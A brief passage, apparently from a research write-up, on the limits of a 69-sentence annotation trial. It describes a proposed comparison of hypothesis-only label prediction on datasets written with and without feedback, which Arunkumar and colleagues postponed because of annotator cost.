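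Sixty-nine sentences are far too few to train a model on. A stronger trial would have people write two large datasets, one with feedback and one without, and compare how well a model could predict the labels in each from the hypotheses alone. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that writing a full-scale dataset with the system would need at least 30 annotators, and they left it for later because of the cost.
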